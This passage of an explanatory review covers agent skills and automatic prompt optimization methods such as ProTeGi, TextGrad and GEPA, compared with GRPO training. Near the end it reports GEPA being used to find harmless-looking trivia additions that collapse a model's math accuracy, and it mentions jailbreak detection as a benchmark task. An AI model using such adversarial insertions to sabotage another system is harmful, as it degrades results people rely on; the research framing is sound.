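| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | −11.5 points |

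The models did worse with their own skills than with none. Some of the skills contained mistakes stated with confidence. In other cases, the agent never found the skills it had written, or wrote them instead of working on the task. The size of the loss is uncertain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites *SkillsBench* as finding an average drop of only 1.3 points.

The benefit of the curated skills may be somewhat inflated. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the conditions showed no measurable difference, and they didn't test whether an equal amount of other text would have helped. The most useful skills often included details that the automated tests checked, such as the required file format. Some contributors may also have had a model's help, so the results don't strictly compare people's work with models' work.

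More guidance wasn't always better. Success rates rose by 19.0 points on tasks with two or three skills, but by 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. The longest and most exhaustive skills added only 0.7 points. Skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases because they prescribed an elaborate method when the agent's usual approach would have worked.

The self-written skills in *SkillsBench* were at a disadvantage because the models wrote them before trying the task, whereas Voyager stored a skill only after it had worked. Results look better when models can learn from feedback. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on 27 streams of code-repair tasks, tested skills written by models raised the average score by 0.055 over an agent that never updated its memory. On WebArena, *Agent Workflow Memory* scored 35.5%, slightly above the 33.0% for SteP, which has 14 workflows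 written by human experts. The two systems also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show whether models or experts write better workflows.

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) had a model revise its skills over several rounds, using scores from earlier versions. The resulting system beat hand-designed methods by a relative average of 16.9%. Its skills describe how to collect and organize useful information for a task, so the result doesn't show that models can write better instructions for the task itself.

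Feedback can also mislead. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested SkillOpt, a program that proposes edits to a skill file and keeps only those that raise the score on a set of selection tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B, the final skill raised accuracy on held-out math problems by 3.6 points. On HotpotQA, one accepted edit raised the score on the selection tasks from 0.620 to 0.776, but the score on held-out questions fell by 3.2 points.

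Part of the explanation is that trying many edits gives luck more chances to produce a winner. If none of k edits is truly better than the original, the best of them will still appear to improve the score by roughly:

apparent gain ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here n is the number of selection tasks and σ measures how much the change in score varies from task to task. In a HotpotQA run with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, SkillOpt tested 20 edits on 100 tasks, and σ was 0.323. The formula gives an apparent gain of 7.9 points from luck alone. SkillOpt accepted an edit that gained 0.8 points on these tasks but lowered the score on held-out questions by 6.2 points.

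## Do textual gradients behave like gradients?

Other researchers built methods that search for better prompts before SkillOpt did the same for skill files. The simplest methods need only a model to suggest new wordings and a set of test questions to score them. Later methods also have a model explain in writing what is wrong with the current prompt. Their developers call this explanation a textual gradient, after the quantity that training uses to adjust a model's weights. If textual gradients do behave like gradients, much of what researchers know about training should also apply to prompts. A developer who wrongly assumes they do may misjudge what the optimizer has learned from its data.

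### From scored guesses to written criticism

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu et al., 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer, in which a model writes candidate instructions and the program keeps the highest-scoring ones. Its instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in one collection and 17 of 21 in another.

OPRO, from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), gives the model more information. In each round, the model reads a list of earlier prompts with their scores and proposes new ones, which the program scores and adds to the list. The best prompts beat human-designed ones by up to 8% on grade-school math and up to 50% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The method depends on the model that proposes the prompts, however. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), which tested it with Llama 2 models and Gemini-Pro, reports that small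 models are limited as optimizers.

A score shows which prompt works better, but not why. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) added a diagnosis of the prompt's errors. Its method, ProTeGi, runs the current prompt on a batch of examples and collects the errors. A model reads four errors at a time and suggests reasons the prompt could have caused them. For each reason, the model edits the prompt to fix the problem, then paraphrases the result to produce more candidates. The four best candidates go on to the next round.

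Scoring every candidate on every example would be expensive, so ProTeGi spends most of its tests on candidates that look promising. In one version, it picks the candidate with the highest value of:

average score so far + c × √(log t / N)

Here t is the number of testing rounds so far, N is the number of tests the candidate has had, and c sets how strongly the search favors rarely tested candidates. With 25 tests per candidate, this rule scored 0.83 on detecting jailbreaks (attempts to get an AI system to break its own rules), compared with 0.77 when every candidate got the same number of tests.

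Across four classification tasks, ProTeGi beat the original prompts by an average of 15.3% and a search that only paraphrased prompts by 3.9%, so much of the gain didn't require criticism of the prompt. Some of the criticism was also poor. After the model missed a jailbreak that asked about child grooming, ProTeGi rewrote the prompt to look for messages about grooming instead of jailbreaks. Scores peaked after about three rounds.

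*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to systems with several connected parts, such as a model whose output goes to a second model or a simulator. It passes written feedback backwards through the system, so each part receives criticism from every part that used its output. In the prompt experiments, GPT-4o wrote the feedback and GPT-3.5 answered the questions. The program used three training examples in each of 12 rounds and kept a new prompt only if it did better on a separate validation set.

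| Task | "Think step by step" | Eight worked examples chosen by DSPy | TextGrad's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 77.8% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
| Sorting words | 76.7% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Grade-school math | 72.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

DSPy, a toolkit that can search for good examples to put in a prompt, found examples that helped as much as the rewritten instructions on two of the three tasks. Combining the two raised the math score only to 82.1%, so the two methods may have been correcting many of the same errors. GEPA later combined written criticism with a search that keeps several different prompts as candidates.

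### One step in numbers and in words

In training, a gradient gives the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes. Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and predicts ŷ = θx. The loss, a measure of error, is L = (ŷ − y)², where y is the correct answer. The weight affects the loss only through the prediction, so the chain rule from calculus gives:

dL/dθ = (dL/dŷ) × (dŷ/dθ)

The table compares one training step with one textual-gradient step. In the invented text example, the expense agent has to report the cost of a restaurant meal. The meal was $40 and the tip was $8.

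| Operation | With a number | With a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Run | θ = 3 and x = 2, so ŷ = 6 | Prompt: "Report the cost of the meal." Answer: $40 |
| Compare with the correct answer | y = 10, so L = 16 | "Answer given: $40. Correct answer: $48." |
| Criticize the answer | dL/dŷ = 2(6 − 10) = −8 | "The answer should include the $8 tip." |
| Turn this into advice on the prompt | dL/dθ = −8 × 2 = −16 | "The prompt should say that tips count as part of the cost." |
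| Update | θ = 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8 | "Report the cost of the meal, including any tip." |

After the update, the numerical model predicts 7.6 and its loss falls to 5.76. The new prompt should produce the right answer. The numerical step uses dŷ/dθ = 2, which follows exactly from the formula, but in the text version a model has to infer how the wording of the prompt led to the answer, and its inference may be wrong.

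Gradients also have a size and a sign. Training multiplies the gradient by a step size (0.05 here), and a small enough step against a nonzero gradient will lower the loss on that example. In ProTeGi, the amount of the prompt that gets rewritten is left to the model, and the result can be worse than the original. The sign also differs between methods. Pryzant and colleagues treat the criticism as a direction that makes the prompt worse, so the editor has to move the opposite way, while TextGrad's feedback describes how to make things better. This makes little practical difference because a model can interpret either kind of comment, whereas confusing the two signs in numerical training would increase the error.

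Yuksekgonul and colleagues call their use of gradients a metaphor, so these differences don't refute their work. A metaphor can still give people wrong expectations about how a method behaves, and researchers can test those expectations.

### Training on wrong answers

Suppose the answer key in the numerical example says 2 instead of 10. Then dL/dŷ becomes +8, dL/dθ becomes +16, and the same step lowers θ to 2.2. The prediction falls to 4.4, farther from the true answer. If textual gradients work the same way, training on wrong answers should produce bad prompts.

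Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet both to answer the questions and to rewrite the prompts. They used three datasets, GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions), Web of Lies (logic puzzles about who is telling the truth) and Multistep Arithmetic (problems with invented mathematical operations). For each dataset, the optimizer worked through 30 training questions in ten batches of three.

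To create wrong answers, the researchers shifted the correct GPQA choice to the next option, drew random answers for Web of Lies, and added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to each arithmetic answer. In other runs, the optimizer received the questions and the model's responses but no correct answers. They also compared the full chain of criticism, advice and rewriting with a one-step rewrite, in which the model read the graded answers and wrote a new prompt.

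They ran each configuration in two ways. The naive version always accepted the new prompt, as ordinary gradient descent accepts new weights. The validated version generated three candidates per batch, tested them on 50 other questions and kept the best one only if it beat the current prompt. They ran 30 trials of each naive configuration and five of each validated one.

| Comparison | Naive, 30 trials | Validated, 5 trials |
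|---|---|---|
| Full chain or one-step rewrite | Full chain better on Web of Lies; no significant difference elsewhere | No significant difference |
| Correct or wrong answers | No significant loss from wrong answers | No significant loss |
| Correct or missing answers | Missing answers hurt on Web of Lies only | No significant loss |

The full chain's one clear win had a p-value of 0.0037. On Multistep Arithmetic, the one-step rewrite had a slight lead, but its p-value of 0.030 was above the study's threshold of 0.025. The study used stricter thresholds than the usual 0.05 because it made several comparisons on each dataset.

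The validated results are much weaker evidence than the naive ones because they come from fewer trials. If wrong answers caused a large harm (0.8 standard deviations), a test with 30 trials would have a 79% chance of detecting it, but a test with five would have only a 12% chance. This matters because the validated version is closer to what people would use. Like ProTeGi and TextGrad, it uses scores to select prompts. The researchers ran few validated trials because each one used so many tokens. The reported experiments cost about $42,500 in total.

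The naive results can't rule out smaller effects either. But the researchers compared correct and wrong answers four times on each dataset, and they estimate a 96% chance that at least one of those comparisons would have detected a large effect. Wrong answers probably don't damage this kind of optimization the way they damage ordinary training, at least on these tasks.

### What the examples contribute

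Melcer and colleagues think the optimizer mostly improves general instructions and rarely picks up a lesson from a particular question. These instructions might be to reason step by step, keep answers within the length limit or avoid giving up too soon. A wrong answer key does little harm to this kind of advice and may even help with some of it. For example, the optimizer can learn from a made-up answer to a logic puzzle that the model shouldn't answer "unknown" so often, but it can't learn this from a missing answer. This could explain why missing answers did more damage than wrong ones on Web of Lies. One high-scoring prompt from a related experiment went further and falsely stated that these puzzles always have definite answers.

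TextGrad's final math prompt fits the same explanation. After 12 rounds, its instructions were to restate the problem, break it into smaller steps, check each calculation and use proper notation, all of which someone could have written without seeing the training questions.

Melcer and colleagues also tested whether a model could improve prompts without any data. Asking Claude to reword the prompt while keeping its meaning did not raise scores significantly, but asking it to improve the prompt's quality and accuracy raised them on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. The full chain, with examples and correct answers, still beat this request on Multistep Arithmetic and, in the naive trials, on Web of Lies. So the examples did help, even though the answers attached to them often mattered little. Studies that report a gain from textual gradients should compare it with the gain from asking a model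 to improve the prompt once, without data.

Another experiment suggests that some of the benefit comes from having more chances to find a good prompt. It used Web of Lies, with a second model as the grader, and included 40 naive trials and 15 validated trials for each number of candidates from one to five. Choosing the best of five candidates improved significantly on the naive version, but testing a single candidate and rejecting it if it did worse did not. In this setting, the optimizer worked partly like Automatic Prompt Engineer, by writing several prompts and picking the best.

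The experiments also tested for overfitting, which occurs when a model learns the details of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Ordinary training usually overfits if it goes through a small dataset many times. Here, accuracy on the 30 training questions was about the same after ten passes as after one. When the training answers were consistently wrong, the optimizer did not learn to reproduce them.

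Other researchers report the opposite problem, overfitting. *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2025) describes TextGrad as highly prone to it, with prompts that focus on individual cases after several rounds. *Local Prompt Optimization* (Jain and Chowdhary, 2025) reports that its optimizer sometimes overfitted too, with prompts scoring close to 99% on the questions used to choose between them. These findings needn't contradict each other, because even if the written criticism contains only general advice, choosing prompts by score can still overfit the selection questions, as happened with SkillOpt. Zhao and colleagues also work on specialized tasks, such as predicting the severity of traffic accidents, where the data may contain details that a model wouldn't know.

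The choice of tasks also limits how far the results from wrong answers apply. Claude could already reason about science questions and logic puzzles, so general advice was enough to help it. But the expense agent couldn't use general skill to work out whether its company counts tips as part of a meal. It would have to learn that from the answers, and if the answer key wrongly left tips out every time, the optimizer would probably write the wrong rule into the prompt. The wrong answers in the Web of Lies and arithmetic experiments were random, so there was no consistent false rule to learn from them. Melcer and colleagues tested only one model and suggest further tests on coding and tool use.

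### Which training tools work on text?

A method can borrow ideas from training even if its feedback isn't a gradient. Jain and Chowdhary, for example, borrowed the idea of updating only some of a model's weights. Their system marks the few words in a prompt that need to change before rewriting it. Across three existing optimizers, this raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 points on math and 2.3 points on a set of harder reasoning tasks. It also let them edit one section of a long prompt that already worked without changing the rest.

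In *Reflective Context Learning*, Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026) tested six such ideas on the same system. They call the analogy with gradients "functional, not formal", since written feedback can be vague, contradictory or wrong. They argue that any system that learns in small steps from limited evidence can overreact to one example or forget an earlier lesson. The remedies researchers developed for training might therefore help with text too.

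They built their baseline on ACE, which stores advice to an agent as a list of separate rules. After a failed task, one model diagnoses the failure and another adds, changes or deletes rules. Claude Opus 4.6 did both jobs, while two smaller models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano, carried out the tasks. The researchers tested both agents on four test sets, for a total of eight settings. Two of the sets were AppWorld tasks, which involve writing code to operate simulated apps, and the other two were web research and ranking chatbot answers. The researchers added each of the six tools to the baseline by itself, then removed each one from a system that had them all.

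| Tool from training | Version for text | Adding it helped in | Removing it hurt in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minibatches | Diagnose up to three failures per round instead of one | 6 of 8 settings | 7 of 8 |
| Group comparison, as in GRPO | Run a task several times and compare a success with a failure | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Credit assignment | Run the task again and have the agent note which rules it uses | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
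| Auxiliary losses (extra training goals) | Make the diagnosis state the type of failure, its cause and what the rules lack | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Replay | Return to tasks that the agent failed earlier | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Momentum | Keep a log of past edits and the reasons for them | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The most reliable technique was comparing successes with failures, which ExpeL also did. On the answer-ranking test, GPT-5.4 Nano scored 62.7% with the baseline and 77.8% with group comparison. The log of past edits serves a similar purpose to momentum in training, though it doesn't average recent gradients as momentum does. Without a log, the editing model may undo a useful change because its input no longer includes the failure that led to it.

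The benefits of the individual tools were not fully additive. The system with all six tools beat the baseline in seven of the eight settings and tied in the other, but it beat the best single addition in only two. Many of the differences are also too small to mean much. On the 150-question web-research test, for example, a score near 40% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

One result shows a clear difference between text and real gradients. In training, the gradient of a sum of losses equals the sum of their separate gradients:

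∇(L₁ + L₂ + L₃) = ∇L₁ + ∇L₂ + ∇L₃

Combining three examples before or after calculating a numerical gradient gives the same result. Vassilyev and colleagues tried both orders with text. In one version, the model diagnosed three failures together, and in the other, it diagnosed each separately and the editing model combined the advice. Diagnosing them together raised the score by 9.4 points on web research and 4.6 on the harder AppWorld tasks, but lowered it by 3.6 on the ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that a joint diagnosis helps when failures have something in common but hurts when each needs its own fix.

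The tools helped most when the agent started with no rules. On the harder AppWorld tasks, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite started with an empty list and reached 72.4% with all six tools, compared with 44.2% for the baseline. When it started with nine good rules, the tools added only 0.9 points. The rules agents learned on AppWorld included specific procedures for its tasks, so agents may learn more from examples there than Claude did on logic puzzles. Repeating the wrong-answer test on AppWorld would show how much of the gain depends on accurate feedback.

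## Can an optimized prompt match reinforcement learning?

Prompts are easier to change than weights, but that matters little if training the weights produces much better agents. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) compared the two approaches by using each to improve the same model on the same six tasks. Its prompt optimizer, also called GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), scored six points higher on average than the reinforcement learning method GRPO and used far fewer rollouts. This is some of the strongest evidence that written lessons can compete with reinforcement learning, but the two methods learned from different information.

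### How GEPA revises a prompt

An AI system may contain several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and another for answering the question. GEPA starts with a simple version of each. It reserves some tasks for choosing between prompts and uses the others for feedback. Then it repeats five steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The program picks an earlier version of the system to improve.
2. **Run it.** The system attempts three feedback tasks. The evaluator returns a score for each attempt and, where possible, a written explanation, such as an error message from a compiler.
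3. **Reflect and edit.** A model reads one of the prompts along with the trajectories, scores and explanations, then writes a new version. The prompts take turns.
4. **Test the edit.** The revised system attempts the same three tasks. If its average score doesn't rise, the program discards it.
5. **Score and store.** If the average does rise, the program scores the new version on all the selection tasks and adds it to the pool.

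When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average on the selection tasks.

In one case, GEPA rewrote a prompt for HotpotQA. The original only told the model to write a search query from the question and a summary of the first search's results. The final version added that the query should target what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the query should name the region.

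### Why keep a prompt with a low average?

Suppose the pool contains three prompts with these scores on three selection tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For each task, GEPA finds the prompts with the highest score. A and C tie on task 1, A leads on task 2, and B leads on task 3. GEPA then rules out any prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A dominates C, so C can't become a parent even though it ties for the best score on task 1. GEPA picks between the other two in proportion to the number of tasks each one leads:

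P(A) = 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3

P(B) = 1 / (2 + 1) = 1/3

B's average is only half of A's, so a search that always edited the best prompt would never edit B. But B solves a task that A can't, so its wording may contain a lesson that A lacks. Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea on four of their tasks. GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping only the four best prompts, as ProTeGi does.

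### GEPA, GRPO and MIPROv2 on six tasks

The main comparison used Qwen3 8B, a small open model. It also included MIPROv2, an earlier optimizer that searches for instructions and worked examples together. MIPROv2 drafted 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples drawn from the system's own successful attempts. It then tested combinations, using the scores so far to choose the next one. GEPA had about as many rollouts as MIPROv2, while GRPO had 24,000 on each task.

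| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer: finding the articles needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench: following exact rules about the output | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA: using an outside model without leaking personal data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
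| AIME-2025: competition math | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math: mixed math problems | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's advantage comes mostly from the two tasks that involve searching for articles, where it beat GRPO by 19.0 and 13.7 points. With 300 test questions in each, gaps that large are very unlikely to be luck. On LiveBench-Math, its 0.7-point lead amounts to less than one question. GRPO won by six points on AIME-2025, but that test has only 30 problems, which the model attempted five times each.

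MIPROv2 did worse than the original prompt on three tasks, including both math tests. A variant of GEPA that combines prompts from different versions of the system lowered Qwen's IFBench score to 28.2, well below the original prompt's score, but slightly raised the average for a second model, GPT-4.1 Mini. On that model, ordinary GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7. Agrawal and colleagues ran GRPO only on Qwen.

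### What did each method have to learn from?

On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's feedback listed the correct articles that the system still hadn't found, while GRPO received only a numerical score. A wrong answer on HotpotQA gets the same score whether the system missed the first article or the second, so GRPO needs many rollouts to identify which behavior to change.

GEPA's lead over GRPO was generally larger on tasks where GEPA received more informative feedback. On PUPA, the feedback only split the score into answer quality and privacy, and GEPA led by 5.2 points. GEPA lost on one of the two math tests and roughly tied on the other, and the paper describes no special written feedback for either. IFBench is an exception. Its feedback named every broken rule, but GEPA led by only 2.7 points. The IFBench test uses kinds of rules that don't appear in the training tasks, so lessons about particular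 rules would have been less useful.

Prompt optimization has the advantage of using written feedback, but the comparison doesn't show that editing text beats changing weights when both methods have the same information. To test that, researchers could hide the explanations from GEPA or give GRPO partial credit for each correct article. Better feedback doesn't fully explain GEPA's gains. On GPT-4.1 Mini, TextGrad had the same evaluators and a similar budget but gained 6.1 points, compared with 12.2 for GEPA. This comparison isn't exact either, because TextGrad couldn't receive separate feedback for each prompt in a system.

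GRPO may also have done worse than it could have. It gained only one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts, and its IFBench score fell. The researchers had at most 150 training examples per task, and 45 for AIME, and they chose the training settings by hand after trying several values. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of all the model's weights. When they trained all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer, GEPA kept a similar lead, so LoRA probably isn't the main explanation there. According to the paper, gradients also accumulated for 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps as the 500 in the training run, GRPO updated the model only 25 times.

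### What a rollout count leaves out

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 rollouts. Across the six tasks, GEPA's full budget averaged about a sixth of GRPO's 24,000 rollouts. GEPA used most of its budget to score prompts on the selection tasks, and needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on feedback tasks to find its best prompts. GRPO's total counts only training rollouts and leaves out its periodic checks on the selection tasks, so the comparison favors GRPO in this respect.

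Rollout counts are also a poor measure of cost because they leave out the model calls GEPA uses to read trajectories and write prompts, and the computation GRPO uses to calculate gradients and update weights. GEPA's runs on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 for all six tasks. The paper gives no comparable price for GRPO, which needed one data-center GPU for training and others to generate rollouts.

A long prompt also adds tokens to the input every time the system uses it, whereas changing the weights doesn't. In Giummarra and colleagues' tests on math problems with Qwen3.8-27B, GEPA's prompt increased the average input from about 163 tokens to 1,414. The model wrote shorter answers, but the total of input and output still rose from 1,382 tokens per answer to 2,253. Answers nevertheless arrived 31% sooner, because the model wrote less and models take longer to write text than to read it.

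### Replacing the weight update with a written comparison

Training-Free GRPO, a method from 2025, keeps GRPO's groups of rollouts but leaves the weights unchanged. Suppose the expense agent attempts one claim four times and succeeds twice. Ordinary GRPO would make every action in the two successful rollouts more likely. In Training-Free GRPO, a model reads all four rollouts and explains why some succeeded. It might find that the agent read the form's help text before entering a date in both successful attempts. The model then adds this lesson to a list, or revises or deletes an existing lesson. The agent reads the list on later tasks.

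The written comparison can pick out the one action that mattered, while GRPO also rewards any irrelevant actions in a successful rollout. But the model may pick the wrong action, and GRPO can correct for coincidences over many groups because irrelevant actions appear in failures too. Neither method learns much when every attempt gets the same reward.

Comparing successes with failures was also the most reliable of the six techniques that Vassilyev and colleagues tested, which is some reason to expect the written version to help. But researchers would have to use the same model for both versions to show that the written one can match the original. Otherwise, a large frozen model with a list of lessons might beat a small trained model simply because it was better to begin with.

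### Which examples should the model read?

*What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) tested how much GEPA-style search depends on which attempts the model reads before editing a prompt. Zhou and Cheng ran a simpler search inspired by GEPA with nine strategies on five datasets. Qwen3.5-9B both carried out the tasks and wrote the prompts.

Showing the model only failures produced the largest average gain, 8.0 points. A roughly even mix of failures and successes gained 7.5. Showing it no examples gained 1.4, which rose to 4.5 when the program checked each new prompt on a few tasks before scoring it in full. As in Melcer and colleagues' experiments on textual gradients, some of the improvement came from generating and testing several prompts, without any diagnosis of errors.

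The failures-only strategy's average gain is misleading because most of it comes from one dataset. On LiveBench-Math, the score rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. Across the other four datasets, the average gain was only 1.5 points, and the score on graduate-level science questions fell by 3.1 points. Zhou and Cheng ran each strategy once per dataset, so smaller differences between strategies could easily change in a second run. In one case, the search kept the original prompt, but that prompt scored 1.1 points higher than when they tested it separately.

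### Do optimized prompts work on other models?

Developers who change models may be able to reuse their optimized prompts. Agrawal and colleagues tested the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B on GPT-4.1 Mini without changing them. The average score rose by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2 points gained when GEPA optimized prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini directly. Most of the improvement came from HotpotQA, where the score rose by 27.7 points. The LiveBench-Math score rose by only 1.1 points.

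Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Beyond the Answer*. They used a simplified version of GEPA to optimize prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2, then tried the prompts on three other models. One of their two tests required algebra proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof.

| Model | GEPA's starting prompt | GEPA's final prompt | Hand-written step-by-step prompt |
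|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.7% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 61.1% | 47.2% |
| GLM 5 | 91.7% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 52.8% |

Pandey and colleagues argue that the optimized prompts rely on habits specific to DeepSeek, but their study, which they call preliminary, gives little evidence that the prompts transfer poorly to other models. Every score they report is a multiple of 1/36, so each test probably had 36 questions. The hand-written prompt beat the optimized one in three of eight comparisons, by one question each time. GPT-5.4-mini gained more on the algebra test than DeepSeek did, and no model scored lower with the optimized prompt than with the starting one. But the results do show why a developer shouldn't assume that an optimized prompt will still beat a simple alternative on a new model.

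### Using reinforcement learning to write the prompt

Reinforcement learning can also improve the model that writes the prompts. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trains a version of Qwen3.5 with nine billion weights to write prompts for gpt-oss-20b. The writer reads ten questions that gpt-oss-20b attempted, along with its answers and whether they were right, and writes a prompt. gpt-oss-20b then tries the ten questions again with that prompt, and its accuracy is the reward that GRPO uses to train the writer. The weights of gpt-oss-20b stay frozen. After training, the system no longer needs the writer, because one prompt serves for the whole task.

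The researchers trained a separate prompt writer for each of three problem sets. On Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, the trained writer's prompts averaged 51.6%, compared with 44.8% for prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% for prompts by Claude Opus 5. On hard reasoning problems, the scores were 27.5%, 23.0% and 22.2%, in the same order. The trained writer also beat GEPA on both sets, although GEPA used GPT-5.6 Sol to propose edits and could choose its final prompt by score. On PlanBench, where the task is to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks, the trained writer averaged 46.6%, behind GEPA at 50.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 58.1%.

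The first two results show that GEPA's final prompt isn't necessarily close to the best one possible. So when a prompt optimizer falls short of reinforcement learning, its search may have missed a better prompt. But finding a better prompt this way took a lot of computation. Training a writer took 12,800 rollouts, and the frozen model had to answer ten questions for nearly every rollout, or roughly 128,000 questions in total.

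The skill also carried over unevenly. On JustLogic, a set of logic problems that none of the writers had trained on, the writers' prompts scored between 53.0% and 54.4%, compared with 48.4% for the original prompt and 65.5% for GEPA, which could work on that task directly. When the Enigmata writer wrote prompts for other models, it raised the score of the larger gpt-oss-120b by 12.3 points on average. It slightly lowered the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4 26B, even though it had read those models' own attempts first.

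Some of these gains may come from making the model reason for longer. Singhal and colleagues chose tasks on which gpt-oss-20b improved a lot when it used more reasoning, then ran it at its lowest reasoning setting. One of the learned prompts forbids guessing and tells the model to trace every step. A developer might get some of the same benefit by raising the reasoning setting.

### When is an instruction enough?

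An instruction helps most when the model lacks information that someone can write down. In a smaller experiment, Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a new type of AMD chip and measured how fully the programs used the chip's processing units. With up to ten rounds of error messages, the average was 4.25%. GEPA turned those errors and relevant passages from technical manuals into a single prompt, which raised the average to 26.85% without changing the model's weights. They optimized and scored the prompt on the same tasks, so this result doesn't show how well it would work on new programs.

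A prompt can also help a model use an ability it already has. Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA on 150 training problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with Claude Opus 4.8 proposing the prompt edits. On 250 held-out problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash improved from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4%. DeepSeek's prompt told it to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in a particular form, which made some nearly correct answers correct. Qwen's improvement seems to involve more than how it writes its answers, since its score on intermediate algebra rose from 63.5% to 92.3%, though that group had only 52 problems.

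Changes in wording can lower scores by much more than they raise them. Agrawal and colleagues had GEPA search for harmless-looking additions that lowered scores instead of raising them. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The model usually ended its response by copying the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. It hadn't become worse at math, so a prompt that fixed this problem would produce a large gain without teaching it anything.

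If the original prompt causes no such problem, there may be little to gain. On HotpotQA, Giummarra and colleagues gave the models ten paragraphs that included the ones they needed, so the models only had to read and answer. For Qwen, GEPA found nothing better than the original one-line prompt. For DeepSeek, it chose a new prompt that scored 1.3 points higher on the selection tasks but no better on held-out questions. By the earlier formula for lucky gains, testing nine prompts on 100 tasks could produce a gain of 3.8 points by chance. In the original study, GEPA gained 20 points on HotpotQA with a system that had to search for its own articles, so advice about searching was useful.

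Some skills are easy to describe but hard for a model to carry out. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) used GEPA to optimize Qwen3-8B's prompt for tic-tac-toe. The best prompt raised the model's rating but left it well below a simple program that wins on the next move if it can and otherwise blocks an immediate loss. That strategy fits in one sentence, so the model's main difficulty was probably applying such a rule to the board. The prompt also made the model's play more repetitive. In 200 games against one opponent, the number of different games fell from 96 to 6.

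Sha and colleagues conclude that the model's weights need to change. In their experiments, supervised training on the correct moves for solved positions improved the model's play, but this doesn't show what reinforcement learning would have achieved. GRPO's lead on AIME-2025 also suggests that weight changes are needed, since solving a hard math problem takes many correct steps that general advice can't supply.

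For a developer who can't change a model's weights or has only a few hundred examples, prompt optimization is a sensible first step if the score being optimized measures what they care about. It costs little to try, and the developer can compare the result with the original prompt on held-out tasks. If the model still fails when the prompt contains everything it needs to know, training is more likely to help. Training also makes more sense when the system handles so many requests that the cost of a long prompt adds up. A developer can combine the two by training the model with the optimized prompt in place.

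## What happens when an agent keeps rewriting its memory?

GEPA ends with a finished prompt, but an agent that learns as it works may revise its notes after every task, each time starting from the previous version. Agents usually keep these notes short through consolidation, in which a model rewrites several trajectories or notes into a general lesson. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that repeated consolidation often helps at first and then damages what the agent had learned.

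### Rewriting everything after each task

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) gives a model a "cheatsheet" of strategies and code snippets, which the model updates after every question. The method needs no answer key because the model selects what to keep. In the cumulative version, the model rewrites the whole cheatsheet each time.

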